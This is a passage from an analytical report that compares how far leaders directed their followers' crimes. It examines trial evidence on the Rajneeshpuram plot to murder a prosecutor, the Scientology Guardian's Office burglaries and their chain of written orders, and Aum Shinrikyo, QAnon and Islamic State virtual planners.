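| Richard Langford | Weapons expert | Attended the first meeting | Three years in prison |
| Alma Peralta | Sheela's aide | Attended planning meetings | Two years in prison |
| Phyllis Caldwell | Member | Bought guns with Stork | Probation for wiretapping |
| David Knapp | Mayor | Borrowed a camera to photograph Turner | Two years in prison for false statements |
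| Ava Avalos | Assistant to Croft | Watched Turner's home and workplace | Immunity |

### How far to trust the witnesses

Croft and Hagan went on trial in July 1995, ten years after the meetings in Sheela's bedroom. Extraditing them from Britain took four of those years. Canby's opinion is the most convenient account of the plot, but Croft and Hagan disputed many of the facts in it. Canby accepted the prosecution's version rather than making his own findings, as appeal judges normally do after a jury convicts.

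Knapp, Langford, Avalos, Peralta and Caldwell had made deals with prosecutors that required them to tell the truth. Several of these deals gave the government the sole right to decide whether a witness had broken the agreement. The trial judge condemned this clause, said he would not enforce it on questions of truthfulness, and told the jury to treat the witnesses with caution.

There was good reason to treat the testimony with caution. Cooper (1995), in *'Love cult' trial witness admits lying*, reported that Knapp admitted in court to having lied repeatedly under oath. At trial Knapp placed both defendants, Croft and Hagan, at the first meeting, but in his FBI interview in late 1985 he had not named Hagan and had said only that Croft might have been there. Caldwell had a complete loss of memory for three years before she remembered that Croft had given Stork money for the guns. Stork, who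 was in Germany and refused to come without immunity, told an interviewer that neither defendant had attended the meeting where the plot began, but she was not a neutral witness either. The jury deliberated for four days and at one point could not agree on one of the two women.

It is much more certain that the plot existed than who attended each meeting. An FBI agent confirmed that Avalos had rented a flat and a car under false names, and she had led him to Turner's house. Prosecutors produced false identity papers and five rusty guns, two of which resembled guns Avalos remembered. In 2005 Stork voluntarily returned to the United States and pleaded guilty, without asking for any concession on her sentence. Her plea came ten years after the trial and did not depend on the deals the defence had attacked.

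Hardly any of this physical evidence bears on who gave the orders. Sheela's circle made its plans mostly by talking in a bedroom, while the Guardian's Office put its instructions on paper. The trial judge also narrowed what the jury heard by removing the attack on Rajneesh's doctor from the indictment and barring prosecutors from linking Croft and Hagan to most of the commune's other crimes. This was fair to the two defendants, because the jury had to decide only whether they were guilty in the Turner plot, not what Rajneesh knew.

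### What Rajneesh knew

At a press conference on 16 September 1985, after Sheela had left, Rajneesh accused her and her colleagues of the restaurant poisonings and of plotting to murder his doctor, his dentist and his companion. He later said she had tried to poison him too. He explained that he had been out of contact with his disciples and so "was not aware of what was being done to them".

Sheela denied all of Rajneesh's accusations. She told the German magazine *Stern* that she had not tried to kill anybody, and that the commune was in debt because of Rajneesh's taste for Rolls-Royces and jewellery. When the interviewer asked about poisoning the water in The Dalles, she replied, "The hell with Bhagwan." Ten months later she pleaded guilty to most of what Rajneesh had accused her of. According to Food Safety News' *Former guru follower decries bio-terror guilt in new Netflix documentary*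 (2021), she has since denied her guilt. Her denials do not help establish whether Rajneesh gave the orders, because she cannot deny committing the crimes and also say who told her to commit them.

Rajneesh's accusations turned out to be largely right, but he could have made them whether he was innocent or guilty. He might have learned the facts from frightened residents as soon as Sheela left, or he might have known them for a year and waited until he had somebody to blame. His press conference brought police and FBI agents to the commune, a strange risk for a guilty man. But a federal grand jury was already investigating, and Sheela had predicted in June that he would soon be arrested.

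Rajneesh's word deserves little trust in any case. When a reporter asked him in July 1985 about the takeover of Antelope, he said that if a few people had decided to bring a dead town to life, "why should I interfere?" But in September he said that his followers had been ugly to take it over. On 14 November he pleaded guilty to entering the country fraudulently and to conspiring to arrange sham marriages. A plea bargain is not a full confession, but this one is hard to reconcile with the picture of a recluse who had no idea what his organisation was doing. Sheela also told *Stern* that he had personally rehearsed her gestures and glances for television, which suggests that he took a close interest in at least her public work.

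At a bail hearing on 31 October, three days after Rajneesh's arrest, the federal prosecutor Robert Weaver argued that Rajneesh was too dangerous to release. The Los Angeles Times' *Assassination Plots on Guru’s Behalf Alleged* reported that Weaver admitted he could not link Rajneesh to the attempts to murder officials. Weaver argued instead that the guru's followers would act to protect him whenever they perceived a threat, "no matter how slight", which in this report's terms means acting on an anticipated wish.

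Weaver had a strong incentive to claim a link if he had one, so his concession carries weight. But he made it before Avalos first testified to the county grand jury on 15 November, the day after Rajneesh pleaded guilty and left the country.

At the 1995 trial, Avalos described what may be the most direct evidence against Rajneesh. She said that because so many people close to Sheela had objected to killing, Sheela took a tape recorder and went to ask Rajneesh what he thought. Sheela then played the recording to the group. It was hard to hear, so one of her assistants transcribed it and read parts aloud. As Avalos remembered it, Rajneesh said that killing people would be necessary if they were to stay in Oregon, and that it wasn't such a bad thing. He also said that Hitler had been a great man with great vision, but that he could not say so publicly because nobody would understand. Disciples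 later called the recording "the Hitler tape".

Knapp gave the authorities a similar story. According to McCormack's *Apocalypse Here*, he said that when Sheela asked what to do about people who opposed Rajneesh's vision, Rajneesh compared himself to Hitler, whom he called a misunderstood genius. This supports the strangest part of Avalos's story, which two people are unlikely to have invented independently. But in McCormack's summary, Rajneesh does not say that killing is necessary. Both witnesses had also made deals and had lived in the same small community, where they could have discussed the tape.

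It is also unclear which killing the tape was about. Avalos named Sheela's former husband, John Shelfer, as one of the objectors, using his disciple name, Jayananda. Avalos and two other witnesses placed Shelfer at one of the meetings about Turner, but his passport showed that he was abroad when those meetings took place. The government conceded that the witnesses had the date wrong. Shelfer testified that he had arrived late at a meeting where people discussed murdering somebody else. If the objections were raised at that meeting, Rajneesh may have been answering a question about another victim, or about killing in general.

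Sheela also chose the question, made the recording and decided who would hear it. She could have asked about enemies in the abstract and presented a rambling answer as permission. Avalos apparently never doubted that the voice was Rajneesh's, and nothing in her testimony suggests that Sheela altered the tape. But the recording was poor and Sheela's assistant made the transcript, so listeners relied on Sheela's circle to tell them what the tape meant.

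A reporter asked Oregon's attorney general, Dave Frohnmayer, who was on the commune's list of enemies, whether Rajneesh had sanctioned the poisonings. Frohnmayer replied that the guru's philosophy was "not incompatible with poisoning". That may be true, but it is equally consistent with Rajneesh ordering the poisonings, Rajneesh hinting at them, or Sheela guessing that he wanted them.

Rajneesh's involvement probably differed from crime to crime. He admitted his part in the marriage fraud. He is least likely to have ordered the attacks on his household, whose victims included his doctor and his companion. Usborne reported that others at the commune thought the doctor had become too influential. The doctor and the companion could both speak to Rajneesh without going through Sheela, so she had her own motive for attacking them, and bugging his room would have served the same purpose. The 1984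 poisonings fall in between. He must have known about the election campaign they were meant to help, since thousands of homeless people had arrived at his commune, but that does not prove he knew about the poisonings.

Avalos's evidence suggests that Sheela proposed the Turner plot and that Rajneesh may have approved it afterwards. Sheela raised the idea after the Byron verdict, before the visit with the tape recorder, and sought Rajneesh's opinion when she could not persuade everyone on her own authority. If Avalos was right about the tape, Rajneesh shares responsibility for what the group went on to do, though he did not start it. Little else connects him to this plot if she was wrong about the tape's content or date.

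The tape could influence the disciples even if it misrepresented Rajneesh. Avalos had joined to follow him, not Sheela, and soon after hearing the recording she was looking for Turner's house. In September she left with Sheela's party, but at a Portland hotel she heard that the others planned to buy a disco in Europe. She called it the stupidest idea she had ever heard and went back. She told the jury that everything she had done until then had been for Rajneesh and the commune, and that the others were now going off to do things for themselves.

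## Trial evidence on Scientology's Guardian's Office

The Guardian's Office put its orders in writing, so they are much easier to trace than the ones Sheela gave in her bedroom. In July 1977 the FBI searched the office's premises in Los Angeles and Washington and seized letters, forms and coded reports that staff had filed like ordinary business papers. A grand jury indicted eleven people, including the founder's wife, Mary Sue Hubbard. The fullest account of how the office worked is the Stipulation of Evidence, which nine of the eleven signed in 1979 at the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

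A stipulation is an agreement between the two sides of a case that the court may treat certain facts or evidence as settled, without witnesses to prove them. According to *Legal papers on the Guardian's Office*, a page in an online archive, the defendants signed this one as part of a plea bargain and later appealed without success.

Nine defendants and their lawyers accepted the Stipulation, an account that incriminated all nine, which makes it better evidence than a prosecutor's speech. But nobody cross-examined its main witness, Michael Meisner, who had run the office's spying in Washington before he went to the FBI. Defendants who are bargaining may also accept inaccurate details. L. Ron Hubbard did not sign the Stipulation, which calls him overall supervisor only because he was Scientology's founder and leader. This establishes his rank but not that he gave any particular order.

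### How the office worked

The office had its world headquarters at Saint Hill Manor in Sussex, its American headquarters in Los Angeles, and local branches in Washington and about thirty other cities. Each level had the same bureaus, for information, public relations, legal affairs, finance and social programmes. The Information Bureau, which did the spying, was called the Intelligence Bureau until July 1973. Its world head, Mo Budlong, explained in a memo that the new name gave it a cover.

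In late 1974 an agent inside a Washington agency reported to Mitchell Hermann, who reported to Meisner. Meisner took his orders from Duke Snider, who ran the bureau nationwide from Los Angeles. Henning Heldt, the head of the American office, was above Snider and reported to Jane Kember in Sussex. Kember reported to Mary Sue Hubbard, who reported to her husband, L. Ron Hubbard. At least six people therefore stood between him and the agent.

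Snider recruited Meisner in the spring of 1973, when Meisner was running a Scientology franchise in Illinois. Meisner trained in Los Angeles from July to October. He learned how to write, label and file reports and proposals, and which officials each one had to pass through. He also learned to follow people, investigate under a false identity, place agents in organisations and steal documents. In January 1974, about seven months after Meisner joined, Kember put him in charge of all intelligence work in Washington.

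The top corner of every document listed the posts it had to pass through, and officials initialled and dated it as it went. A junior who wanted to do something new filled in a form called "completed staff work". It set out the problem, the supporting information and a proposed solution, and ended with two lines, "approved" and "disapproved", for a senior to sign. On this form, an official's initials meant that they agreed with the proposal.

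The form let subordinates take the initiative with their superiors' approval. In December 1975 Meisner thought an agent would learn more at the Justice Department than at the local prosecutor's office, where the plan called for one. His superiors liked the idea, told him to submit the form and approved the proposal by telex. In May 1976 Richard Weigand, who had taken over Snider's job, wanted to drop a target that no longer served any purpose. Heldt replied that only Kember could cancel it, because she had approved it. Kember's staff were supposed to get a signature before acting, whereas the officials Kershaw describes often acted first and hoped for approval afterwards.

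### How Kember got the Interpol files

In a handwritten letter on 21 November 1973, Kember gave Heldt an open-ended order to get the files on Hubbard at the Washington bureau of Interpol, the international police organisation. She mentioned that the Guardian's Office already had some papers about Interpol, "illegally obtained", so Heldt could hardly have thought she would insist on a lawful method.

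In July 1974 Snider ordered Meisner to prepare a "project", the office's word for a detailed plan, to achieve a goal Kember had chosen. Meisner proposed to infiltrate the Interpol bureau, then in the Treasury building, and obtain everything it had on Scientology and Hubbard. Snider approved the plan by return of post, and Meisner assigned Hermann to carry it out.

Hermann did not get the files. On 29 April 1975 Heldt sent Kember's old letter to Weigand. The legal bureau was already requesting the files under the Freedom of Information Act, but Heldt thought that was too slow and wanted Weigand's staff to obtain them in the meantime. Weigand replied three days later that the work had not begun. In June Kember issued a new order, drafted by Budlong, and this time specified the use of "infiltrators or clandestine agents".

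In the spring of 1976, a Guardian's Office agent working at the Drug Enforcement Administration told Meisner that the Justice Department had opened an Interpol liaison office. Meisner entered the office with Gerald Wolfe, an agent working at the Internal Revenue Service, but the filing cabinets were locked. They returned a week later with lock-picking tools and failed again. On the third visit, Meisner brought Sharon Thomas, an agent who worked as a secretary at the Justice Department. They found a safe combination in a card index on someone's desk, and the safe held the cabinet keys. Thomas and another agent then copied about three feet of documents, some of which concerned Interpol's history and a symposium for the heads of police colleges.

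The papers Kember wanted were in the courthouse office of Nathan Dodell, a government lawyer who was defending federal agencies against Scientology's lawsuits for records. Wolfe noticed that Dodell's secretary had left her keys on her desk. He and Meisner had them copied at a locksmith's, and Meisner dropped the originals in the hallway near Dodell's office. On 21 May 1976 the two men let themselves in and copied about six inches of documents. Meisner telephoned Weigand that night, and Weigand congratulated him.

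This was exactly two and a half years after Kember's letter. Although the order came from the head of the office, Kember and Heldt had to renew it, and it succeeded only after the office had trained agents in several departments and one of them was lucky.

### The infiltration of the tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was deciding whether Scientology's churches should pay tax. On 21 October 1974 Kember issued Guardian Order 1361, which listed numbered targets and the official responsible for each. Target 10, assigned to Meisner, was to get an agent into the IRS headquarters in Washington immediately and obtain its files on Hubbard and Scientology. Other targets covered the IRS offices in Los Angeles and London and the tax lawyers at the Justice Department. Kember's order was explicit about which offices to infiltrate and what to take.

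Meisner and Hermann had been interviewing Scientologists for the job without success. Cindy Raymond, who managed the collection of documents from Los Angeles, then picked Wolfe, and the IRS hired him as a clerk-typist on 18 November. Another officer, Don Alverzo, had already flown in from Los Angeles with a transmitter hidden in an electrical outlet. On 1 November Hermann had planted it in a room where tax officials were about to discuss Scientology, and he and Alverzo had taped the meeting over a car radio outside a nearby museum. Snider sent a transcript to Budlong, with a copy to Mary Sue Hubbard, and warned that it could do great damage if their enemies got hold of it, because of new federal laws and the mood of the courts after Watergate.

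In the first five months of 1975, Wolfe copied a stack of documents about ten feet high. The bureau could not keep up with the indexing, so in May Gregory Willardson, one of its managers, asked headquarters for more money. He also filled in a purchase order for $3,141.20 to cover a week's supplies. The office used its ordinary expense forms to pay for the work on stolen papers.

The staff knew they were breaking the law. On 20 May Willardson sent a message to headquarters through Kember and Heldt, saying that he had looked up the relevant statutes and that much, perhaps most, of the bureau's most successful work was second-degree burglary, a felony.

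A week later Mary Sue Hubbard wrote to Kember and Heldt that they should "use any method at our disposal" to win the tax case. Taken alone, this instruction would have let her say later that she had meant lawful methods. But Meisner had been sending her copies of stolen tax documents since December, and in June Heldt reported to her that the Information Bureau's main contribution to her strategy was to finish collecting what Order 1361 called for. Because she received written reports on the methods, she could not easily claim that her instruction had been vague, and there is no record that she objected.

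The office rewarded such work. In September 1975 Willardson asked Kember to commend the staff who had handled the large volume of documents. She signed the commendation and asked him to keep it confidential because it named people in the bureau. In 1976 Hermann recommended Meisner, who had supervised the tax thefts, for three advanced courses of auditing (Scientology's form of counselling). Hermann also drafted an award letter to Meisner for L. Ron Hubbard to sign, but the nine defendants did not agree that Hubbard had signed it or even seen it.

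### How burglary became part of Snow White

Snow White was the office's programme on government records about Scientology. Its stated aim was to correct false information in them. According to *Guardian Office operations*, a page in an online archive, the original plan dates from 20 April 1973. Historians generally attribute it to Hubbard.

The office was ready to steal within about three months of the plan, if not earlier, which does not fit well with the idea of a lawful campaign that slowly went bad. In the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Her Majesty the Queen v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1997), Justice Rosenberg described how Bryan Levman, who ran the office in Canada, visited Sussex in June and July 1973 and confirmed with headquarters that intelligence work could include placing agents and stealing files. Meisner began learning the same techniques in Los Angeles that July, and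 by November Kember had the stolen Interpol papers.

The lawful and unlawful methods then helped each other. In 1975 Scientology sued the IRS for its records. In response, an IRS lawyer, Charles Zuravin, gathered all the relevant papers in his office, numbered them and gave Scientology's lawyers an index showing which ones the agency meant to withhold. Raymond sent the index to Meisner. Wolfe received a list of the withheld papers by number and used it to find and copy them in Zuravin's files.

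In March 1976 Raymond proposed making this arrangement permanent. She asked Mary Sue Hubbard to approve a covert programme that would "parallel and back-up" Snow White by getting files that were not legally available. She said the bureau had been doing this for a year. Mary Sue Hubbard wrote on the form that she approved and that it fitted beautifully with the bureau's existing work. Kember issued the order the same day, telling staff to get in as employees or janitors, or under false identities, and to do nothing that could reflect on the Church. By July Raymond had a list of 136 government agencies to infiltrate.

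The table shows who took the main decisions in the campaign for government files and at what level of the organisation.

| Date | Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | Get Interpol's files, method left open | Kember (world) |
| July 1974 | Infiltrate Interpol's Washington bureau | Meisner proposed (local), Snider approved (national) |
| October 1974 | Place agents in the tax service | Kember (world) |
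| June 1975 | Use infiltrators to get Interpol data | Budlong drafted, Kember issued (world) |
| January 1976 | Send Alverzo to pick locks at the tax service | Heldt and Weigand (national) |
| March 1976 | Add a covert programme to Snow White | Raymond proposed (national), Mary Sue Hubbard approved (world) |
| April 1976 | Try a burglary in Dodell's office | Weigand (national) |
| May 1976 | Copy the secretary's keys | Meisner (local) |

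World headquarters in Sussex mostly set the goals, while national and local staff decided where and when to break in. But Kember had prescribed infiltration in writing by October 1974, and Mary Sue Hubbard approved the practice as a whole in 1976, so junior staff did not invent the burglaries and hide them from headquarters.

### The courthouse and the cover-up

After Meisner and Wolfe spent a second night in Dodell's office, a librarian and a security guard reported them. Hermann nevertheless told Meisner to go back and steal Dodell's personal files, because the Guardian's Office wanted material for an operation to get Dodell removed from his job. On 11 June 1976 an FBI agent confronted Meisner and Wolfe in the courthouse and took Meisner's false IRS identity card.

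The second half of the Stipulation deals with the cover-up, which became a separate conspiracy charge. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the office prepared a false story, and the FBI then arrested Wolfe. After a court issued a warrant for Meisner, the office hid him. It gave the FBI and the grand jury false handwriting samples, kept revising its story, and eventually put Meisner under guard. He escaped once. Wolfe testified to the grand jury on 10 June 1977, and the office then questioned him about his testimony. Meisner left Scientology that month and surrendered to the FBI, and the searches followed within weeks.

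The office had to keep two of its own people silent to protect its senior officials. Wolfe cooperated with the office. Meisner had been loyal enough to hold a national post in the bureau during the first summer after the courthouse incident, but his colleagues probably gave him a reason to talk by guarding him. He also knew more than Wolfe because, as a supervisor, he saw orders and reports that an agent never reads.

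### Whether Hubbard directed the office

Because Hubbard was only an unindicted co-conspirator, prosecutors never had to prove at trial that he had taken part. They had some reason to believe he had. He created the office in 1966 and assigned it intelligence work. By the 1970s, only he, his wife and Kember could issue a Guardian Order. Staff gave top priority to anything that concerned the couple personally.

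The closest documented link between Hubbard and the spying is an order that Heldt and Weigand wrote and Kember issued in December 1975. It called for agents in the federal prosecutors' offices in Washington and Los Angeles, as part of an "early warning system" that would reveal any lawsuit or subpoena against the Hubbards before it arrived. Heldt and Weigand wrote it to carry out the first target of an earlier order from Hubbard. The Stipulation does not quote that target, so Hubbard may have asked for spies, or he may have asked only for timely warning and left the means to others.

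The system also meant nobody had to consult Hubbard when a threat appeared. On 14 April 1976 a judge asked Dodell in court whether the government had thought of questioning Hubbard under oath. Within two weeks Weigand ordered Hermann to monitor Dodell's intentions, to collect anything that might get the judge removed from Scientology's cases, and to see whether a burglary was possible. Weigand could be sure Hubbard did not want to testify, and could rely on a standing order.

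Hubbard may be more directly linked to a plan against Paulette Cooper, a journalist who had written a book critical of Scientology. In April 1976 the office planned to frame her for threatening to bomb a Scientology building and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. According to *Guardian Office operations*, Hubbard approved the plan and annotated it, signing with the letter "R". If so, he personally authorised a serious crime. But a single initial is weaker evidence of identity than prosecutors had for most of the signatures in the burglary case, where Meisner recognised the writing and an expert examined it. The plan also had a different purpose from the burglaries, so his approval of it would not prove that he ordered them.

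The Church of Scientology, by contrast, has described the Guardian's Office as autonomous. In *Affidavit of Monique E. Yingling*, Yingling (2002) submitted to a Florida court two memoranda that her law office had sent to the IRS on the Church's behalf ten years earlier. According to the memoranda, the Guardian's Office worked behind locked doors with its own chain of command, and its intelligence staff concealed sensitive work even from their colleagues. In this account, Kember and Budlong decided by themselves to use illegal methods because they believed the religion's survival was at stake.

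According to the memoranda, Church managers first learned of the crimes in June 1981, from documents attached to lawsuits. In July David Miscavige, a young executive who later became Scientology's leader, organised a takeover. Mary Sue Hubbard resigned, withdrew her resignation within a day and resigned again. Her husband did not hear what the managers had found until September, and expressed shock. The Church dismissed or demoted hundreds of the office's staff and disbanded it in 1983.

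Some of this is credible, since senior staff did restrict who saw the stolen papers, and the memoranda cite a prosecutor's testimony that only a small percentage of the office's own people knew of the crimes. But Mary Sue Hubbard, the founder's wife, signed the Stipulation in 1979. If managers learned nothing until June 1981, they had all missed her admissions in court for well over a year. According to the memoranda, the office had presented the prosecutions as persecution, which may explain ordinary members' ignorance better than that of executives. Yingling's clients were also applying for tax exemption, which the IRS granted in 1993, so they had a strong reason to blame an office that no longer existed.

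The claim that Kember and Budlong acted alone also conflicts with Mary Sue Hubbard's handwritten approval of March 1976. The Church's account can be true only if she belonged to the rogue group too. She reported directly to her husband, and the couple were living together in Florida in late 1975, so she could have told him everything, or kept it from him, without leaving a written record. There is strong evidence that he supervised the office and benefited from its work, but only circumstantial evidence that he knew about particular burglaries.

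### Whether the organisation answers for the office

Canadian courts had to decide whether a church was guilty of what its Guardian's Office had done. Between 1974 and 1976, Scientologists took jobs at the Ontario Provincial Police and the provincial Ministry of the Attorney General, swore oaths of secrecy and passed confidential papers to the Toronto office. In 1992 a jury convicted the Church of Scientology of Toronto of two counts of breach of trust, along with Jacqueline Matz, who had supervised the agents. The judge fined the Church $250,000. In April 1997 the Court of Appeal for Ontario dismissed both appeals.

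A corporation has no mind of its own, so Canadian law attributes to it the acts and intentions of its "directing mind", a person who actually runs some part of its affairs. To convict the corporation of that person's crime, prosecutors must show that the crime fell within the work assigned to him, was not totally a fraud on the corporation, and was at least partly intended to benefit the corporation or did partly benefit it.

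The Toronto church argued that the Guardian's Office was a separate body, run from England, that had worked in secret. Kember testified for the defence that she had authorised the crimes, and that in doing so she had abused Church doctrine and the task Hubbard gave the office. A loyal believer would also want to say this, because it blamed her and cleared both the Church and its founder.

The jury rejected the argument, and Rosenberg thought it was entitled to. The Toronto church's board of directors existed only on paper. The Guardian's Office chose the directors, who had to sign undated letters of resignation. On security matters, the office could give orders to the church's managers, but they could not give orders to it. The church's income paid for the office's work. Rosenberg concluded that the people who controlled the corporation had committed or authorised the crimes, so it did not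 matter that the board had never approved them.

The defence also argued, based on a recent Supreme Court decision, that a directing mind must make policy and that the Toronto staff merely carried out Kember's policy. Rosenberg answered that on this view the corporation would have no directing mind. He also thought that prosecuting only individuals would not be enough, because managers might then become more secretive to protect the institution. His decision makes it hard for an organisation to escape liability by taking its real orders from abroad and keeping a powerless board at home. It does not settle what Hubbard knew, since the jury did not have to decide that.

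The court also considered whether the Church had shown remorse. Rosenberg gave it credit for removing the people responsible and changing its structure. But the Church had told the authorities nothing until police seized its documents in March 1983, and even then it blamed individuals. He accepted evidence that it had stopped the crimes because discovery was becoming too dangerous. The Church had given the IRS a more flattering explanation of the reforms.

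### Paper and memory

In the Toronto trial, the judge excluded some of the prosecution's documents because of how the authorities had obtained them, and seven theft charges collapsed. The rest of the case depended mainly on five former members who had immunity. One of them, Levman, admitted that he had lied under oath about a failed burglary. Prosecutors in the Oregon murder case had a similar problem with Knapp and the other cooperating witnesses.

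The Washington evidence included seized papers, which settled the kinds of questions that witnesses in Oregon could only argue about. Avalos and her colleagues disagreed over who had attended which meeting ten years before, but Raymond's proposal of March 1976 has each official's initials on it, most of them dated. Investigators could also check the papers against the victims' files. A tax official who had attended the bugged meeting produced his own memoranda of it, and they covered the same discussions as the transcript the FBI had decoded.

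Investigators still need witnesses to interpret documents. Without Meisner, the FBI might not have known that "Silver" was Wolfe's code name or that "Judy" had come to mean burglary. A name on a distribution list does not prove that the person read the document, so Mary Sue Hubbard's handwritten notes are stronger evidence than the dozens of copies Meisner addressed to her.

Missing documents prove little, because people may have followed instructions to shred them. The FBI found one letter in a file even though Raymond had headed it with such an instruction. The seized exhibits also came from the offices of L. Ron Hubbard's subordinates in Los Angeles, so they are a poor guide to what he received or said at home. As a result, investigators could reconstruct Kember's orders almost week by week but had to rely on inference for Hubbard, as they did for Rajneesh.

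Kember probably needed the paperwork despite the risk, because she was in Sussex and her agents were in Washington. Unlike Sheela, who could walk across the commune and ask what had happened, Kember relied on reports to decide whom to reward and what to target next. In January 1975 Hermann wrote a note attesting that he had placed an agent at the IRS, and he attached stolen documents as proof.

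## Groups with a directing leader and followings with no inner circle

Rajneeshpuram and the Guardian's Office both had a full operational layer, so neither shows what devoted followers would do without one. Three other cases allow a comparison. In Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, the leader worked through lieutenants with the titles of government ministers. In QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, millions of people followed an anonymous author who had no lieutenants. The Islamic State, a jihadist organisation, had members in Syria who guided isolated sympathisers in other countries by private message.

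The cases also differ in their aims, their wealth and the police forces they faced, so comparing them can suggest what an inner circle adds but cannot measure it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in 1984 as a yoga group. As it grew, a small circle of early devotees took over its administration, and senior members eventually headed more than twenty "ministries". The group first sought power legally. According to The Japan Times' *Chronology of Aum developments* (2004), Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990, and all lost.

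By then members had already murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was threatening to expose the group, along with his wife and baby son in 1989. In June 1994 they released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 they released the gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people by the court's count and injuring thousands.

The Tokyo District Court found that Asahara had ordered these attacks and that each had a practical purpose. According to WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*, an article in an archive of religious news, he wanted to kill a judge in Matsumoto who was hearing a civil suit involving Aum. The court also found that he and his senior followers planned the subway attack in a limousine two days beforehand, hoping to prevent police raids. Police raided Aum's premises anyway two days after the attack and arrested Asahara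 in May, according to World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

The Japan Times' *Asahara denies guilt in gas attack 16 other cases* (1997) reported that Asahara blamed his disciples, telling the court that he had "issued an order to stop" the subway attack but that they had defeated him. He meant Yoshihiro Inoue and Hideo Murai, two of his lieutenants. Murai was already dead. Asahara's lawyers argued that he was too frail to control his followers and that they had acted on their own initiative. The Japan Times' *Saving best for last guru verdict done deal* (2004) reported that the lawyers also argued the killers had misunderstood his teachings.

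His own statement does not help this defence much, because a leader who orders his followers to stop an attack knows about it beforehand and expects them to obey. Rajneesh, by contrast, claimed to have known nothing.

The court rejected the defence on 27 February 2004, convicted Asahara on 13 counts involving 27 deaths, and sentenced him to death. It had sentenced 11 disciples to death in earlier trials, and the judges in all of those cases had concluded that the disciples acted on Asahara's orders. These consistent findings are strong evidence, but weaker than a dozen independent investigations would provide, because the trials probably relied on many of the same witnesses. Those witnesses had reason to blame Asahara, even if doing so did not save the 11. CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, a collection of press reports, notes that Asahara never gave coherent testimony and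 that Japanese courts convict 99% of defendants. The American think tank CNAS (2011) later studied Aum's weapons programmes by interviewing and corresponding with the group's former leaders, so its account also depends heavily on what the lieutenants chose to say.

Aum first admitted Asahara's involvement in January 2000. The admission weakens the defence, but it came three weeks after a law aimed at monitoring the group took effect, when its new leaders had good reason to distance themselves from him.

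The evidence that Asahara gave orders is therefore much stronger than the evidence against Rajneesh or Hubbard, neither of whom stood trial for his lieutenants' violence or burglaries. Asahara's reasons for giving the orders are less clear, and the Japan Times Weekly's *The guru's role in murder* (2004) complained that the trial had left them largely unexplained.

In a July 2000 ruling against two of the subway attackers, Toru Toyoda and Kenichi Hirose, a judge found that they had carried out Asahara's orders and had also acted of their own volition, according to a newspaper report posted by CESNUR (2000). A leader remains responsible for an order even when a disciple is responsible for deciding to obey it, so the runaway-disciples defence is wrong to treat these as alternatives.

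Many people besides the planners took part in Aum's crimes. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2004* (2004) reports that prosecutors brought 189 people to trial. By August 2004, 166 of them had final, fixed-term prison sentences, 87 of which were suspended, which suggests that many defendants had played minor parts. An organisation this large can do things that no isolated believer could, but it also leaves many potential witnesses.

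### QAnon

In October 2017 someone calling themselves "Q" began posting on anonymous message boards. Q claimed to have secret knowledge of President Trump's struggle against a ring of powerful child abusers. The posts were short and cryptic, and many were questions. Volunteers collected them and published interpretations of them, and other readers followed whichever interpreter they found convincing.

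These volunteers interpreted the leader's messages as a lieutenant would, but unlike Sheela, they had no private access to the leader and read the same posts as everyone else. A reader who disliked one explanation could find another within minutes. The volunteers could therefore influence what people believed, but they had no special authority to tell anyone what to do.

Few QAnon followers committed crimes. Jensen and Kane (2021), in *QAnon Offenders in the United States*, counted 101 people who had allegedly committed ideologically motivated crimes by 22 September 2021. Sixty-one of them took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January that year. Two others acted in 2016 on an earlier theory called PizzaGate, which leaves 38 people in almost four years. If QAnon had even one million followers, 101 offenders would be about one in 10,000. Jensen called this a "low base rate" in the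 University of Maryland's *Researchers track QAnon crimes find links past trauma*. The count omits anyone whom the police did not catch or whose belief in QAnon never became public, but offenders would still be rare unless these omissions were enormous.

QAnon followers' crimes also differed from Aum's. Jensen and Kane (2021), in *QAnon-inspired Violence in the United States*, found that many offenders had mental health problems, used drugs or came from disrupted families, and that the threat of violence was mainly within the household. They recommended treating the problem as a public health issue rather than a counterterrorism one. Aum's members attacked a judge and a lawyer who endangered the organisation, whereas someone acting alone on a conspiracy theory is more likely to hurt people nearby, which doesn't help the movement.

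The Capitol attack is the main exception, since dozens of adherents acted in the same place at the same time. But they joined a crowd that had gathered for a rally in support of Trump, and Q had posted nothing since 8 December. Some of the 61 offenders may have coordinated in small groups, which the count doesn't measure. Still, scattered followers can act together without lieutenants of their own if somebody else sets a date and a place.

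QAnon meets only part of what Kershaw's theory requires. Q had a recognisable aim but no offices or promotions to hand out, and a follower who committed a crime could expect no visible reward for it. The theory therefore does not predict that followers would try to outdo each other. The low crime rate is consistent with this, but it would also be expected if most people who hold violent political beliefs never act on them.

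### The Islamic State's virtual planners

When the Islamic State controlled territory in Syria and Iraq, some of its members used encrypted messaging apps to help sympathisers abroad prepare attacks. Researchers often call these members virtual planners. In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit counts a plot as virtually planned only if the perpetrators had sustained online guidance and no physical connection to the organisation, such as having trained with it. On his reading of the research, such plots made up between a fifth and half of all Islamic State plots, depending on the region.

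Using court files and interviews, Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) found in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs* that Islamic State planners had been in contact with the perpetrators in at least eight of 38 US plots and attacks between March 2014 and March 2017. Most of the effort came from about a dozen English speakers in the Syrian city of Raqqa, whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". The best known was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker.

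From Syria, Hussain did several of a lieutenant's jobs by message. He persuaded Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio who had wanted to travel to Syria, to attack at home instead, and suggested the targets. When Munther Saleh in New York asked whether religion permitted a friend to die in an attack on the police, Hussain ruled that it did. He also gave instructions to Usaamah Rahim in Massachusetts, who passed them on to an accomplice and so became a kind of local lieutenant himself.

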